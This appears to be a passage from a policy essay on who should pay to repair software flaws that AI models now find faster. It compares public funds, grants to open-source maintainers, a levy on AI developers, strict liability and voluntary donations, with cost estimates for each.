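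The same idea could work for code. Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort* proposes a neutral body for open-source packages whose maintainers can't fix a flaw in time. The body would take over a copy of the package, patch it, and handle later reports. Chainguard sells secured open-source software and would be an obvious contractor for such a body. Operators that use the package would still have to switch to the new copy.

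Limiting aid to operators that cannot recover their costs would exclude most large electric utilities and banks. Paying for one engineer at each of about 2,000 rural hospitals would cost $300 million a year. Adding the water teams would bring the total to about $900 million every year, close to OpenAI's one-time commitment in September. Some struggling operators would narrowly miss any cut-off.

IFP's plan is larger but puts less emphasis on wages. IFP proposes raising $2.4 billion over three years from government, charities and industry. Of this, $1.4 billion would go to open-source security, including pay for people to inspect flaws and patches, and $1 billion would go to companies and non-profits building AI tools for infrastructure defenders. IFP imagines an AI assistant that helps every hospital or power plant administrator install patches and adjust software that conflicts with them.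 This would be valuable if it worked, especially where engineers are scarce, but nobody has shown that it would remove the need to test updates on physical equipment.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Congress should ideally pay for diagnosis and patching at important non-profit organisations.

Whatever the design, the government would need to find out whether the money improved security. One method is to look for a correlation between open-source projects' funding and their security practices, as Messieh (2024) did in *O$$ security*. A correlation alone could be misleading, because well-run projects attract donors more easily. A repair program could do better by comparing how long flaws stay open at operators that receive money and at similar ones that don't.

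### The open-source debate after the PHP attacks

The PHP flaws of October 2026 drew much wider attention to the question of who pays maintainers. Two days after the patch, Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers and that corporations should contribute money and people. Hamerel (2026), who works for a French software cooperative, estimated in *Who Keeps the Web Running?* that a large part of the web relies on a few dozen developers. She argued that PHP's model of collective development without an owner would last only if it was funded. In November, Il Post's *I volenterosi che tengono in piedi internet* (2026) explained to general readers in Italy how much of the internet depends on individual volunteers.

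The PHP case only partly supports them. With more paid staff, the project might have fixed the bugs when researchers first found them. But many websites were running versions too old to receive the patch. More money would have helped those sites only if it had paid for adapting the fix to those older versions, and the sites' owners would still have had to install it.

People who agree on funding open source disagree about who should pay. Quintin wants corporations to pay. The Federation of American Scientists wants a public fund. Its *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* cites Germany's support for the maintainers of Log4j, a library whose flaw caused a worldwide emergency in 2021. The Elcano Royal Institute wants European governments to attach conditions to their funding, such as security audits and open decision-making. It accepts that public funding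 won't be enough, because defence and other needs are competing for the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

OpenJS Foundation's *The Real Supply Chain Risk* (2026) argues that the danger from an open-source project depends on both its flaws and its capacity to respond to them. If that is right, a few hours of paid work a week would help an overloaded project more than another free scan. But some volunteers don't want a second job, so a fund would also have to hire people the maintainers trust.

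### The case for charging AI developers

Easterly argues that if AI companies' models can "industrialize vulnerability discovery", the companies should help industrialize repair too. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that a company that markets its model by citing the critical bugs the model finds has a responsibility to help fund the fixes.

AI also raises costs by helping attackers. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. In the earlier example of patch timing, a fivefold rise in the chance of attack increased an operator's expected cost by $52,000 a patch. If AI causes such a rise, developers earn money from the models while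 operators pay the added cost. The argument for charging developers is then the same as the argument for making a factory pay for its pollution.

AI developers have some reason to pay voluntarily. The Atlantic Council notes that in April 2026 a North Korea-linked attack on Axios, an open-source software package, affected a developer tool at OpenAI. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo thinks paying would be good business because AI-driven attacks could make customers slower to adopt AI.

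The main argument against charging AI developers is that they did not create the flaws. A vendor or maintainer wrote the faulty code, often decades ago, and the attacker chose to exploit it. When an AI developer finds a flaw and reports it privately, everyone who installs the patch is safer.

The extra repair cost caused by AI depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose AI finds flaws that make a utility spend $100,000 on repairs this year instead of spreading the same spending evenly over ten years. At 5 per cent interest, the ten later payments would be worth about $77,000 today, so AI has cost the utility about $23,000, plus any overtime. If nobody would ever have found the flaws, the whole $100,000 is an extra cost. If attackers would have found them first, the utility may have gained from the early warning.

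Charging a developer for each flaw it reports would be a mistake. At $1,000 a report, Anthropic would have owed about $5.1 million for the 5,087 reports it had sent by November. The company could easily afford that, but it could avoid the charge by reporting fewer flaws, and attackers who kept their findings secret would pay nothing. The charge might discourage developers from looking for flaws, just as the "tax on looking" might discourage vendors from testing their products. Charging only for reports that turn out to be wrong would give developers a reason to check them first, but it could still discourage them from reporting real flaws that are hard to prove.

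A charge based on revenue avoids this problem, but some developers have little revenue. Anyone can download GLM 5.1 and run it without paying its Chinese developer. The US government could tax American cloud companies that host such models, but not an attacker who runs one on his own machines. The companies that would pay the most are those that sell their models through monitored services and block many attacks.

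Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck told ReversingLabs that AI could produce many doubtful findings and then patch them with AI-written code that introduces new flaws to find and repair. That risk is a good reason to spend developers' money on human reviewers as well as on more AI.

AI developers are most clearly responsible for the work their own reports create, such as checking findings and reviewing patches for open-source code. They know which projects they have sent reports to and can estimate the hours involved. It is harder to show that they are responsible for a water utility's cost of installing patches, because that cost also depends on the vendor's design, the age of the equipment and the utility's past choices. Taxpayers are a more sensible source of money for installation when the operator can't recover the cost.

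### A levy, a pooled fund, liability or gifts

| Method | Who has proposed it | What it would pay for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on AI developers | Apparently nobody, in any detail | Whatever repairs the law allowed | Misses developers of free models |
| Pooled fund | Easterly | Open-source testing, repairs and maintainers | Companies might not contribute |
| Liability | Supporters of strict liability, and the draft SAFE AI Act in a limited form | Losses after an attack | Hard to prove which model caused the harm |
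| Voluntary gifts | Anthropic, OpenAI and others already make them | Mostly access to AI models | The donor chooses the amount and the form |

A levy would raise money steadily, and developers could not avoid it by keeping quiet about flaws. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so a levy of about 1.3 per cent on that company alone would cover the $900 million for water teams and hospital engineers. Spreading it over several developers would lower the rate. The United States already taxes each barrel of oil to help fund the clean-up of spills. But a levy on all AI revenue would also apply to uses unrelated to software flaws, such as a law firm summarising contracts, and developers would probably pass much of the cost on to those customers.

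Easterly calls her proposed pool the Great Refactor Fund. She wants it to meet three goals by the end of 2028: map and test a billion lines of critical open-source code, strengthen the riskiest 250 million, and modernise or continuously secure at least 100 million. The plan builds on a 2025 proposal by the policy researchers Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry to use AI to translate about 100 million lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The translation would remove whole classes of flaws, leaving maintainers with fewer to patch.

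Mapping which programs depend on which others may be the hardest part. Calderone, who supports the proposal, warned that different programming languages use incompatible tools and that such a map goes out of date almost immediately. In *Let’s Coordinate Before We Raise Another Billion Dollars*, Shimel (2026) objected that there were already too many separate efforts. Even if the fund met all its goals, operators would still have to pay to install the improved code.

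Strict liability would make an AI company pay for harm its model caused, even if nobody could show it had been careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for the idea but warns that it might not work and could restrict open-source AI. A utility would have to show which model an attacker had used, and a careful attacker leaves little evidence of that. The utility could not claim the cost of a patch that prevented an attack, because there would be no damage to compensate. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers models' unintended actions, so it might not help when a criminal deliberately uses a model to break in.

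In August and Tunca's model, making network providers pay for users' losses was generally the least effective policy and often reduced investment in security, because providers protected themselves by serving fewer users. An AI developer held liable might similarly refuse more security requests, including those from defenders.

Donations need no new law and can start quickly. In March 2026, seven companies and AI labs, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers deal with vulnerability reports, according to the Atlantic Council. At $150,000 each, that would pay for about 83 engineers for a year. But most of what AI developers give is use of their models, not cash. If OpenAI paid a tenth of its $1 billion commitment in cash, that would pay for more than 650 engineers for a year at the same rate.
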